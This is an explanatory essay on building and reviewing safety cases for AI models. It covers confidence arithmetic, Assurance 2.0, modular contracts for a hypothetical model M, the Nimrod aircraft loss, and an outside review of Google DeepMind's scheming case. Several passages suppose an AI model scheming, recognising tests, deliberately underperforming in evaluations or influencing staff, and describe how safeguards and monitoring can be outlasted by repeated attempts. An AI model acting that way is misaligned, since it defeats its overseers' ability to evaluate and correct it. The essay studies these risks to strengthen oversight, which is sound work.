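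The reply is convincing for the extreme cases, but less so for claims that reviewers only just accept and for teams with an interest in how the integrator divides their work. It also doesn't answer Graydon and Holloway's main objection, that proponents need controlled experiments or historical studies to show that practitioners get trustworthy numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby justify their formulas with derivations and worked examples, and they report that few participants in surveys and interviews show much enthusiasm for quantitative methods.

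Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, in *Confidence*, argue by contrast that a proper risk assessment needs a number for the confidence in a claim. A calculation described by Bloomfield and Rushby shows why. Suppose M's safety case gives the yearly chance of a serious attack as 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 1 in 10 if the case were wrong, and the integrator is 95 per cent confident in the case. The overall chance is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.6 per cent. This is six times the figure in the case, and most of it comes from the possibility that the case is wrong. A developer that reported only the 1 in 1,000 would badly mislead its executives.

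People can interpret the same verbal statement of confidence differently. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion partly to officials reading the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But they also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers trusted figures that understated the danger while engineers had serious doubts they had not put into numbers.

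The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case stated their confidence in words with fixed meanings rather than in numbers. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false, and graded the answer on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the tests gave moderate confirmation that current models do not reliably show the particular situationally aware behaviours in the test suite, but only weak confirmation that the models lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment. A single percentage for "the model lacks situational awareness" would have hidden that difference. More recent work has not yet produced numerical estimates either. The worked example in the 2026 paper on understanding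 by Barrett and colleagues was still too immature for an estimate of confidence.

For M, the arithmetic is probably most useful for finding out which doubts matter. The integrator can calculate the joint doubt about the two legs with no shared fault (1 per cent) and with a 5 per cent chance of one (5.3 per cent). If the developer would release M at the first figure but not the second, the decision depends on whether the teams tested the same outdated version or relied on the same weak prompts. The integrator can check both of those, but nobody can check whether 5 per cent was the right number.

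## Can structured formats join separate contributions into one argument?

M's integrator can check for a shared fault only if each team has stated which version it tested and how. Structured formats make these details harder to leave out. Assurance 2.0 requires a stated reason for every step in an argument. Modular safety cases let each team write its own part and state the terms on which other parts may rely on it.

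### Assurance 2.0, step by step

Bloomfield and Rushby set out their method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), partly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The method uses CAE notation but allows only five kinds of argument step, which they call blocks:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. For example, "M adds little risk" might become "M adds less than $10 million to the expected yearly damage from cyber attacks".
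- Decomposition divides a claim into narrower ones.
- Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to assess, as when a red team's failure stands in for the failure of real attackers.
- Calculation derives a figure in one claim from figures in others.
- Evidence incorporation connects the lowest claims to test results and other evidence.

A side-claim states why each step of the argument is justified. In the cyber-misuse case that Barrett and colleagues analysed in 2025, detecting an attack, updating the safety case and taking the model offline fit into the promised seven days only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends, and the side-claim for that step states this condition. A reviewer can then ask what would happen if staff finished updating the case on a Friday evening and nobody with the authority to take the model offline was at work until Monday.

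The integrator evaluates the argument in three stages, starting with the positive case for the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive where possible, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the side-claim and the claims below it are true. Two rules are enough. One joins separate claims A and B into the single claim "A and B", and the other derives C from "A and B" and "if A and B, then C". In M's case, A is the capability team's finding, B is the safeguards team's, and the threat modellers supply the side-claim "if A and B, then C".

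Test results cannot prove a claim in this way, so the integrator has to judge whether they are strong enough for her to treat the claim as true from then on. Her confidence after a test doesn't show how much the test contributed, because she may already have been confident before it. One measure of the evidence's weight is therefore the change in her confidence, P(C | E) − P(C), where C is the claim and E the evidence. A test that raises her confidence from 90 to 92 per cent has a weight of 0.02, while one that raises it from 50 to 80 per cent has a weight of 0.3.

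A related formula gives the value of a second piece of evidence:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

Suppose that after one test the integrator is 70 per cent confident in the claim that M's ability is limited. If the capability team repeats the test with slightly different prompts, she might put the chance of a pass at 95 per cent overall and 97 per cent if the claim is true. A pass would then raise her confidence only to about 71 per cent. If an outside group uses quite different methods, she might put these chances at 70 and 95 per cent, and a pass would raise her confidence to 95 per cent. A second pass adds most support when it would be unlikely if the claim were false.

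The negative stage is a search for defeaters, which come in three main types:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a published way around M's safeguards.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as a gap in the red team's logs would.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 miles per hour. The driver seems to be breaking the speed limit, until we learn that the car is on a private road.

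Barrett and colleagues want people outside the developer to take part in this search, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

In the last stage, the integrator records the doubts that nobody could remove and decides whether they are small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for a case in which "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision", a phrase that Barrett and colleagues quote.

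This procedure would improve M's case considerably, because the integrator would have to write down the missing warrant for generalizing from novices to all attackers. But Barrett and colleagues warn that an argument can follow the rules and still be circular or use a key term in two senses. M's case could still mix the two meanings of "M's ability" without breaking any rules.

### Checking that the parts agree

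Barrett and colleagues designed the coherence checks in their 2026 paper on understanding to extend Assurance 2.0, and tried them on a safety case for RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp's chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, and its safety team hopes to reuse Google DeepMind's published safety case about scheming. Four people, with two advisers, worked on the trial for 12 weeks.

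| Check | Question for reviewers | Result for RobotCorp |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Does the top claim follow, and does it survive a search for defeaters? | Not yet. An earlier draft would have supported the top claim if every assumption, side-claim and piece of evidence had held up |
| Whole-case | Does any part contradict or weaken another? | The case relies on DeepMind's argument for extra support but elsewhere describes it as flawed |
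| Ontological | Does everyone use the terms in the same way? | The team replaced DeepMind's undefined "severe harm" with a figure, but "stealth" and "basic situational awareness" still lack adequate definitions |
| Consensus with outside sources | Does the case agree with other cases and fields, and explain any differences? | British guidance on human insiders covers motives, which the case hardly mentions |

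Comparing the AI to a dishonest employee was probably the most productive step. A scheming AI resembles one, so the team read guidance on such employees from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. They realised that their safety case ignored several risks, including that the agent might influence RobotCorp's staff or help an outsider get into its systems. They would have been less likely to find these gaps by rereading their own argument.

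The checks also changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent throughout the company to whether to pay for more work on controls for an agent that only the product developers would use. This is encouraging, but the people who wrote the case also checked it, and they already knew about the contradiction over DeepMind's argument. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the checks would reveal contradictions a case's writers had missed.

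For M, the most relevant question may be one that Barrett and colleagues list under "social coherence": whether the views of the case held by people in different roles, or working on different parts, fit together. (They also ask reviewers to look for pathological coherence, which authors achieve by leaving out awkward facts.)

### Modules, borrowed claims and contracts

Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, developed modular safety cases for aircraft computers that can run many combinations of software. Writing a case for every combination would cost too much, and a case for only one would be out of date after the next upgrade. Kelly's solution was to divide the case into modules, each with its own claims, evidence and context, and to publish an interface for each module. The interface lists:

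- the claims that other modules may use
- the evidence and context behind them, including all assumptions
- any claims that the module needs somebody else to support
- anything it borrows from a named module

In GSN, a claim borrowed from another module is an "away goal". The borrowing module shows the claim with the name of the module that supports it, and only the supporting module may add support for it.

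To join two modules, an engineer first looks for claims that one needs and the other supplies. She then checks that their evidence and context are consistent, and finally that every item one module cites from the other exists. She records the result in a contract, which lists the modules, the matched claims, the context and evidence she found consistent, and the references she confirmed. As long as each module keeps to the contract, its authors can change its contents without affecting the other modules.

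Kelly admits that the consistency check is "easily stated but in reality hard to satisfy". In the simplest example, one module assumes an operating temperature of 10 to 20°C and another assumes 20 to 30°C. The conflict is obvious once both ranges are in the interface. A conflict is harder to notice when one team's calculation treats two components as independent while another team's diagram shows a connection between them. Kelly attributes the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket to undeclared assumptions of this kind. Its engineers had reused software from Ariane 4, which flew a different path.

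Even perfectly matched modules do not make a complete case, because parts that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. Kelly therefore recommends separate modules for interactions, but M's case has none. The capability team studies what M can do, and the safeguards team studies what users can get out of the product, but no team is responsible for studying what M can do with the product's tools.

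### What it cost in practice

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a group of aerospace companies, tried these ideas on the mission computer of a military aircraft, with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence. They wrote a modular case alongside the ordinary one, so the aircraft project did not depend on the experiment.

The companies wanted to reduce the cost of changes. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* that, for all but trivial changes, the cost of re-certifying an aircraft system depended on the size of the system rather than the size of the change, and often approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. The trial showed that a modular case was feasible for this kind of computer, but the method for re-certifying only the affected parts was still under development, so the companies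 had not yet achieved the savings they wanted.

A modular safety case takes extra work at the start, because engineers have to predict likely changes, choose module boundaries to contain them, and find every dependency between components. Fenn and colleagues think this work is most worthwhile for large, complex systems with predictable changes, reusable parts and cooperative suppliers. They identified the dependencies by hand from a finished design, and expect greater benefits if a team starts earlier. They also found that too many modules made the overall argument hard to follow, so they placed some modules inside others.

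*Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, a companion paper by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, describes problems with the contracts themselves. Kelly had proposed writing them as tables, but the engineers found it hard to fit everything in, and the tables had no place for the reasoning that connected one module's claim to another's. The engineers replaced each table with a small GSN argument. The current GSN standard includes contract modules of this kind but also permits tables.

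Their example shows how a narrowed claim can mislead. One module depends on the computer preventing unwanted communication between programs. Another contains the claim that the computer keeps programs in separate partitions, which seems to meet that need. But a note further down in the second module limits the evidence to partitions p and q, so an engineer who borrowed the claim without the note would think it covered every partition.

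Engineers also cannot require the two contexts to be identical, because modules from different specialities seldom describe their context in the same terms, and a difference in wording need not be a conflict. Fenn and colleagues ask for an argument that the borrowed claim satisfies the need within the borrower's context, and that both contexts can be true at once. They say assessing this compatibility needs further work.

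There is little evidence about the benefits of structured formats in general. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case, which is evidence of wide acceptance but not of better decisions. Assurance 2.0 has fewer users. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, at most two of the 19 safety practitioners named it as a way of gaining confidence in a case.

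### A contract for model M

The threat modellers' claim relies on findings from both the capability team and the safeguards team, so those findings must hold for the same model, product and attackers. M's integrator could ask each team to state which ones its finding covers.

| Term | Capability module | Safeguards module | Entries agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 7 | 9 | No |
| Tool access | None | Web browser and code execution | No |
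| Attempts allowed per attacker | 10 per task | 20, then the developer suspends the account | No |
| Threat assumed | A novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 | A novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 | Yes |

The mismatch between versions 7 and 9 is the easiest to find, because a simple program could compare the two entries without any information about AI. SCSC similarly advises that software can do some structural checks, such as looking for circular links or unsupported claims, but that reviewers need expert knowledge to criticise the argument itself. Somebody still has to decide whether the difference between M's versions matters. The capability team could test version 9, or the integrator could argue that the last round of training left M's hacking ability unchanged, though she would need evidence.

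The row on attempts shows a less obvious problem, because the red team's 4 per cent success rate is for single attempts. If each attempt has an independent 4 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96²⁰). The real chance may be lower, because a request that fails once will often fail again. Even so, the safeguards might stop most attempts but fail to stop most attackers, which makes the claim "the safeguards stop most misuse" ambiguous.

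The limit of 20 also depends on the monitoring team suspending the account. The safeguards module therefore needs a supporting claim from the monitoring module, but the monitoring team has claimed only that it catches at least 80 per cent of planted misuse within a day. A determined attacker could make far more than 20 attempts in that time. So the safeguards team's claim, at least if it is about attackers, depends on the monitoring team's finding, which can't be treated as just a backup.

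The entries in the row on the assumed threat are identical, which makes it easy to miss that the teams mean different things by them. The capability team means somebody with little experience of hacking, while the safeguards team means somebody with little experience of tricking AI models. A student who has spent a year getting chatbots to break their rules and has never attacked a computer is a novice by the capability team's definition but not by the safeguards team's, so the claim about the safeguards doesn't cover him. He may also be one of the people who would gain most from M.

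Comparing the text would not reveal this difference in meaning, because the words are the same. Barrett and colleagues recommend automated tools for checking terms in a case that covers many specialities. Such software could list every use of "novice", but a reader would still have to suspect that the meanings differ. The integrator could ask each team to describe someone slightly too skilled to count as a novice. The capability team might describe a junior security analyst and the safeguards team a regular on a forum for tricking chatbots, which would make the difference obvious.

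### Hidden dangers and unspoken objections

The row on tool access applies to the earlier example, in which the capability team reported only in an appendix that M could take over a poorly defended server if it had tools. The contract shows the integrator that the team's main claim covers only a model without tools, so that claim cannot support a conclusion about the product. If she asks the team for a claim that can, someone will probably find the server result in the appendix.

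However, the contract omits the danger. The capability team published the evidence for its claim, and the appendix doesn't support that claim. A hurried integrator might fill the gap with a plausible warrant, such as "tools make little difference to a model this weak", and never learn what the team found.

She would also have seen nothing if the contract had no row for tools. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) describes a method that lets engineers assure each component without knowing about the others. But somebody who knows the particular field still has to verify that the contracts are complete. SCSC illustrates this with engineers who test software on one processor and install it on another that runs at a different speed. A checklist is unlikely to include processor speed unless somebody has already made that mistake.

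The contract helps much less with the conflict over expert rights, in which the safeguards team and the threat modellers each dispute the other's claim. Even if the two teams agree on every row of the contract, so that the modules fit together and the top claim follows, both still think the risk is unacceptable.

An interface gives a team nowhere to record its opinion of another team's claim. Fenn and colleagues would also let only a module's owner decide which of its claims are public. This is a sensible way to prevent confusion, but it gives each team something close to the expert right that produced the contradiction. If the teams kept to their own modules, the integrator would find it harder to notice that they both object to the conclusion.

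Assurance 2.0's search for defeaters can solve this problem if the integrator invites every team to challenge the whole case. The case would then include the safeguards team's objection to the threat modellers' conditional and the threat modellers' doubts about the safeguards. But if the integrator asks each team for defeaters only to its own claim, she will probably hear neither objection. GSN also has a notation for attaching such challenges to any claim or link.

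### When one team tests again

Suppose the teams settle their differences, and the contract now requires M to solve at most 25 of the 100 attack tasks, in version 9 with the product's tools. The capability team gets a result of 19, then finds better prompts a month later, reruns the tests and gets 23. Under Kelly's rule, a change to one module doesn't affect the others as long as the module still meets its contract, so no other team has to do anything. If the result were 28, the threat modellers would have to reconsider whether the added risk is still small.

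Kelly advises authors to publish limits for this reason. If the capability team had published "M solves 19 tasks", any different result would have broken the contract. Software can also help the integrator trace the effects of a change. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that compares the old and new versions of a system and marks each part of its GSN case for revision, rechecking or reuse. If the capability team found that M solves 28 tasks, the integrator would want that team's claim marked for revision and the threat modellers' conditional marked for rechecking.

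But stopping at the edge of the module would be a mistake even when the new result is 23, because the better prompts drew more ability out of M. If the red team used the old prompts, an attacker with the new ones might succeed more than 4 per cent of the time. The capability team has kept to its contract but found a defeater for the red team's claim. To prevent the mistake, the contract would have to list the prompts as evidence that both modules share, so that a change to them reopened both.

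A new version of M causes a bigger problem because every finding in M's case depends on the same neural network, whereas replacing a display in an aircraft may leave most other components unchanged. One more round of training could change what M can do, how often it refuses and whether it recognises tests. Every team would then have to recheck its finding, so the modular format would save little work, though it would still help the integrator see which findings were out of date.

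Under RobotCorp's proposed rule, the claim about code oversight applies to a particular combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. When any of these changes, the agent may only suggest code, and cannot add it to the product, until the company has validated the new combination. M's developer could similarly limit each new version to a small group of trusted users while the teams repeat their tests. The integrator would also need a single list of which module versions belong together. SCSC recommends such a list because otherwise a change to one module's version number could force edits to every module that cites it.

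### Component safety cases for M's customers

The companies that build products on M need a safety case for their own use of it. Carmakers have a similar problem with parts whose manufacturers do not know which car will contain them. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The manufacturer states the assumptions of use under which its safety claims hold, and the carmaker has to check that the car meets them.

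This would suit general-purpose AI, but in August 2026 Barrett and colleagues reported that frontier developers did not make such component safety cases available. The trial team therefore tried to use Google DeepMind's case as one, and found three obstacles:

- The case covers Google's internal use and relies partly on Google's own oversight of its staff and systems. A customer buys the model without that oversight.
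- The outside reviewers took "severe harm" to mean losses of more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp could not accept losses above $10 million.
- DeepMind's authors and the reviewers had found defeaters that nobody had resolved.

RobotCorp's team had to design its own controls, including physical limits on the robots, and expects to drop DeepMind's argument from the next version of the case.

Barrett and colleagues want developers to publish the conditions under which their claims hold, a model's known failures, and test results tied to an identified configuration. M's developer might state that version 9's safeguards stop at least 95 per cent of a skilled red team's attempts, provided the customer leaves the safeguards on, adds no tools beyond the browser and code execution, and suspends an account after 20 refused requests. A bank that wanted to connect M to its payment system would then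 know that the claim did not cover its plan. Developers might hesitate to publish such conditions, since customers could hold them to the claims.

Barrett and colleagues also expect claims about what a model cannot do to stop working for the most capable systems. They suggest that a case based on alignment could serve customers instead, because it would hold in any setting, but they know of no such case.

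The RobotCorp case also seems to be the closest published example of an AI safety case assembled from several organisations' modules, although RobotCorp is fictional. Habli and colleagues use GSN's modular features to connect arguments about ethics, the whole system and the AI model, but their research group designed the structure that joins these arguments.

RobotCorp's team also faced the problem of harms being left out when the argument is divided into parts, which any case from several organisations would probably share. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm in three months. The team allowed 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice and 1 in 40,000 each for scheming and for mistakes, and left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases that it did not write. These allowances add up to 1 in 10,000, but the total supports the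 top claim only if every possible harm is covered by some part. Counting a harm twice would only make the estimate more cautious, but the estimate could be too low if each group left a harm to another, such as harm from an employee deliberately taking advantage of the agent's mistakes. The team's rule is to assign mixed cases to the dominant cause, but it has not yet tested the rule on any.

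## Can a well-structured safety case hide a broken justification?

RobotCorp's team worried that separate groups might each leave the same harm for another group to address. Something similar happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in the air on its way to a mission over Afghanistan, then caught fire and exploded, killing 14 people. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

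### Three organisations and one hazard

Fuel probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a duct that carried hot air through the lower fuselage. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, gives the temperature of the pipes as 400 degrees and traces the danger to design decisions from the 1960s onwards. This part of the aircraft had no system for putting out fires, and the safety case did not address that.

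The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, when the Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years. Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave blamed all three in the executive summary of his review, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints.

| Organisation | Role | Main failings, according to the review |
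|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Carried out the first two phases | Left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many |
| The MOD's Nimrod project team | Managed the work and carried out the third phase | Gave the management to a fairly junior person, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and accepted the work |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting, and signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports |

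BAE left the duct, Hazard H73, open and unclassified, but at handover meetings in 2004 it gave the other two organisations the impression that it had finished the task. That November, a section of the same duct system ruptured on another Nimrod, which the review says should have been a "wake up call". The project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable", on grounds the review calls manifestly inadequate.

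In effect, the project team relied on BAE to have analysed the hazards and on QinetiQ to object if it had not. QinetiQ relied on what it heard at the meetings. Behind this was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long, so the safety case seemed like a formality. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

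Haddon-Cave also blamed the conditions in which the project team worked. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes repeated reorganisations and a target of cutting the output costs of the MOD's logistics organisation by 20 per cent in about five years. The project team's leader told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a level of senior oversight above him. In 1998, an official report warned of low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force, but a meeting that discussed it dismissed such concerns as crew-room talk without substantial evidence. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the individual failures but did not excuse them.

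The Nimrod safety case failed the support test most clearly. Its top claim was that the aircraft was acceptably safe, but no argument connected that claim to the hazards that nobody had assessed. It also failed the consistency test, since BAE's reports listed hazard H73 as open while the other two organisations signed off the work as complete.

The recovery test is less straightforward here because there was no good reason for accepting H73 to recover, but anyone who opened BAE's reports could have seen that. The project team then made the gap harder to notice by replacing "Open" with "Tolerable". After that, only a reader who asked why the risk was tolerable would have found the problem. M's integrator would make the same mistake if she filled a missing warrant with a plausible sentence of her own.

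### Neat diagrams

The Nimrod case was not unusual. Haddon-Cave lists a dozen weaknesses in military safety cases, several of which come from how organisations divide the work. Project teams routinely hired consultants who knew little about operating the aircraft and might never have visited one. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in the Nimrod's case, and very few knew it existed. Auditors tended to check the process of writing a case rather than its content.

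Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former inspector of railways told him that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

A tidy diagram can make these weaknesses harder to see. Kelly, who developed modular safety cases, warned against seven traps in a 2008 article. One is the "illusion of pictures", in which a complex, colourful diagram makes the people who write and read it overconfident. In another, a GSN diagram claims that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to the hazard log, although the real situation is more complicated. A diagram of the Nimrod case could have contained that claim and followed the rules of GSN at every link, with H73 listed in the log.

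Haddon-Cave has seen GSN drawings that were yards long, and he thinks that complexity gives false comfort. He also warns that a GSN diagram starts from the goal of showing that the system is safe, so its authors may let that conclusion determine the logic.

### Arguing for safety and arguing against it

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases in general encourage confirmation bias, and therefore advises engineers to try to show that the system is *unsafe*. Haddon-Cave similarly called many safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies and recommended renaming them "risk cases". He agreed with John McDermid and Kelly at the University of York that a case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe.

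In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. But according to Feakins and colleagues, the MOD rejected risk cases. They also criticise AI researchers for suggesting that developers review risk cases alongside safety cases, because Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases. This objection seems to be mostly about the name, since an argument for the opposite conclusion to a safety case's could still be useful, whatever engineers call it.

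Defenders of safety cases can reply that the format allows for doubt, since authors can add defeaters to a diagram and Assurance 2.0 makes the search for them a separate stage. Kelly puts part of the blame on an "imbalance of skills", where an organisation has someone to build the argument but nobody to challenge it. The remedy would then be a good critic rather than a different kind of document. But appointing a critic may not be enough, because the critic also needs time, access and a reason to look for faults. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case and still signed off reports it had not read.

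The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the two activities should not compete, because safety engineers use the case to gather evidence about risks throughout development. The method should work this way, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case started three decades late and mostly expected to confirm what they already believed.

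In 2006, William Greenwell, John Knight and two colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, based partly on a survey of real ones. Its categories include circular reasoning, omission of key evidence and misleading use of language. M's case has had examples of all three: the two teams each tested less because of the other's finding, the server result was left in an appendix, and "M" had two meanings. However, finding fallacies in a safety case does not show that the system was dangerous, or that its engineers would have reasoned better without a safety case.

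Habli and colleagues concede that there is no conclusive evidence that safety cases work. Comparing accident rates before and after their introduction would not settle the question, because governments often introduced safety cases after a disaster, alongside other reforms that may have helped. The remaining evidence is mostly the judgement of experienced people. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, though he says that in some fields they had become part of the problem. His claim that a careful case would have saved XV230 is plausible, since BAE had already listed the hazard and somebody only had to assess it properly.

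### Pathological coherence

In their 2026 paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues warn that "coherence has a dark side", since organisational myths, explanations invented after the fact and over-polished safety cases can all be highly coherent. They call coherence pathological when it comes from ignoring or suppressing things that should have been considered.

This matters for the consistency test because the easiest way to remove a contradiction is to delete one side of it. Barrett and colleagues therefore give reviewers six prompts for finding defeaters. The table paraphrases the prompts and applies them to the Nimrod and to M.

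| Question for reviewers | Nimrod | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case leave out awkward facts? | BAE did not disclose how many hazards were still open | The main report omits that M can take over a server if it has tools |
| Does a doubt appear in one part but have no effect on the conclusion? | H73 was "Open" in a report, but the project team accepted the work as complete | A footnote gives the tested version as 7, and the top claim covers version 9 |
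| Do the authors take other explanations seriously? | They took 30 years of flying as proof of a safe design | They take a perfect test record as proof that M is harmless, although M may recognise tests |
| Is the case coherent only because it draws the system's boundary narrowly? | Military cases for old aircraft often covered the design and ignored ageing | The claim about ability covers M without its tools |
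| Do dissenting experts appear in the case? | Front-line engineers had no part in it | The case reports each team's finding but not its objections to the others |
| Does the case absorb surprises too easily? | The 2004 duct rupture did not lead anyone to fix the hazard | The 40 accounts that obtained attack code appear only as a success for monitoring |

Narrowing a claim is often the right response to a defeater, but the boundary of the argument should match what the developer intends to do. RobotCorp's team narrowed its decision along with its claim. M's developer would narrow only the claim if it wrote about the bare model and then released the product.

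A decision-maker may sense that something is wrong before she can say what it is. Barrett and colleagues treat this unease as a reason to search for pathological coherence. If the unease survives the investigation, it becomes a defeater. Otherwise, someone records how it was resolved. This seems sensible as long as nobody treats the absence of unease as evidence of safety, since the people who signed off the Nimrod safety case seem to have felt comfortable with it.

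### Fluent documents

Barrett and colleagues also worry about documents that AI systems write. In the past, a good safety case was fairly strong evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it without that understanding. An AI system can now produce a document that looks coherent even if no person understands the argument, and pressure to release quickly leaves reviewers less time to notice.

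The risk is greater when several teams contribute, because merging their reports can remove differences in wording that are useful clues. Suppose the capability team's draft refers to "people who have never hacked anything" and the safeguards team's draft refers to "people who have never tried to trick a chatbot". An integrator who read both would probably notice the difference. If she asked a language model to merge the drafts into one clear document, it might replace both phrases with "novices". The result would be easier to read and would appear to pass the consistency test, but it would hide the fact that the two drafts described different groups of people.

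The integrator can still use such tools. She could ask the model to list every difference in wording before it changes anything, have each team approve the changes to its own part, and keep the original reports in the record. A reviewer could then check the edited version against the original reports.

### The outside review of Google DeepMind's case

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case were much more critical than those of the Nimrod case. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people spent about one day a week on it for three months. Most belonged to Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and one was from the nonprofit SaferAI. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but had little contact with them in between.

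The reviewers used Assurance 2.0 and followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Each member first read the case alone and noted concerns, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. Two members then each checked the logic of one branch of the argument and criticised each other's work. The team also built its own model of the system and its own list of ways harm could occur. Finally, it wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against relying on the case.

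The reviewers could easily follow the two branches of DeepMind's argument, that severe harm by scheming requires both stealth and situational awareness, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. They praised DeepMind for being unusually open about the argument's structure and some of its weaknesses.

The conclusion still follows if the model turns out to have only one of the two abilities, but this backup is weaker than it looks. Both sets of tests matter only if the first branch is true, and a model that deliberately did badly in tests could make both results misleading. The reviewers point out that DeepMind gives no proof that this did not happen.

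They could not reconstruct several other parts of the justification, besides the meanings of "AI model" and "severe harm":

- **The decision.** They could not tell whether anyone had used the case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or whether it was only a research exercise.
- **The setting.** The case covers "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also gives few details of the oversight that would apply.
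- **The evidence for a central premise.** DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" for its claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI models to employees.
- **The remaining doubts.** DeepMind names defeaters of its own and expects the case to hold in the near future anyway, but doesn't estimate the risk they leave or say why it is acceptable.
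- **The expiry date.** The case doesn't explain what behaviour would make it invalid, although the developer is trying to improve some of the abilities that the model is supposed to lack.

The missing evidence for the premise is the most serious of these gaps, because the whole first branch depends on that premise. Besides the CrowdStrike outage, the reviewers mention Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes in 2012 and cost it over $460 million. That loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion for severe harm, which weakens the example. Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could limit its premise to deliberate harm, but it would then need a reason to think that ordinary oversight stops deliberate harm more reliably than accidents.

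The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a real deployment decision, without knowing whether it had supported one. If the case was only research, the absence of some documents is not a fault. Other missing documents may exist inside Google, where the reviewers could not see them. METR, by contrast, read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

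Still, the structure of DeepMind's case helped outsiders find its weak points. They could identify a premise, see what evidence DeepMind cited for it and check whether that evidence existed. The three organisations behind the Nimrod case asked fewer questions, even though they had far better access.

Many of the recommendations follow from what the reviewers lacked. Developers should state which decision the case supports, define the harm it rules out, describe the system and its setting, and share the hazard analysis behind the case. If evidence has to stay secret, they should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.

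The reviewers also recommend that outsiders work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, how much rigour the decision needs and which parts of the case are weakest before reading the developer's view. This could work quite well for M. A reviewer who knew only that the product can browse the web and run code would probably list attacks on servers as a possible harm, and would then wonder why the main reports did not mention them.

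But one round of such a review took about four person-months, and the reviewers accept that developers under commercial pressure will want faster ones. They think closer contact would have let them send the case back early and ask for the missing analysis first. That would save effort only if the developer had not already set a release date.

### What AI safety cases leave out

One of the reviewers' counter-cases is that tests of a finished model cannot justify deployment without evidence about the developer's processes and organisation. Feakins and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI safety cases in general. In aerospace, they write, engineers consider a system safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not just because test planes don't crash. In AI safety cases, the argument is mostly that a model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it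 at the end.

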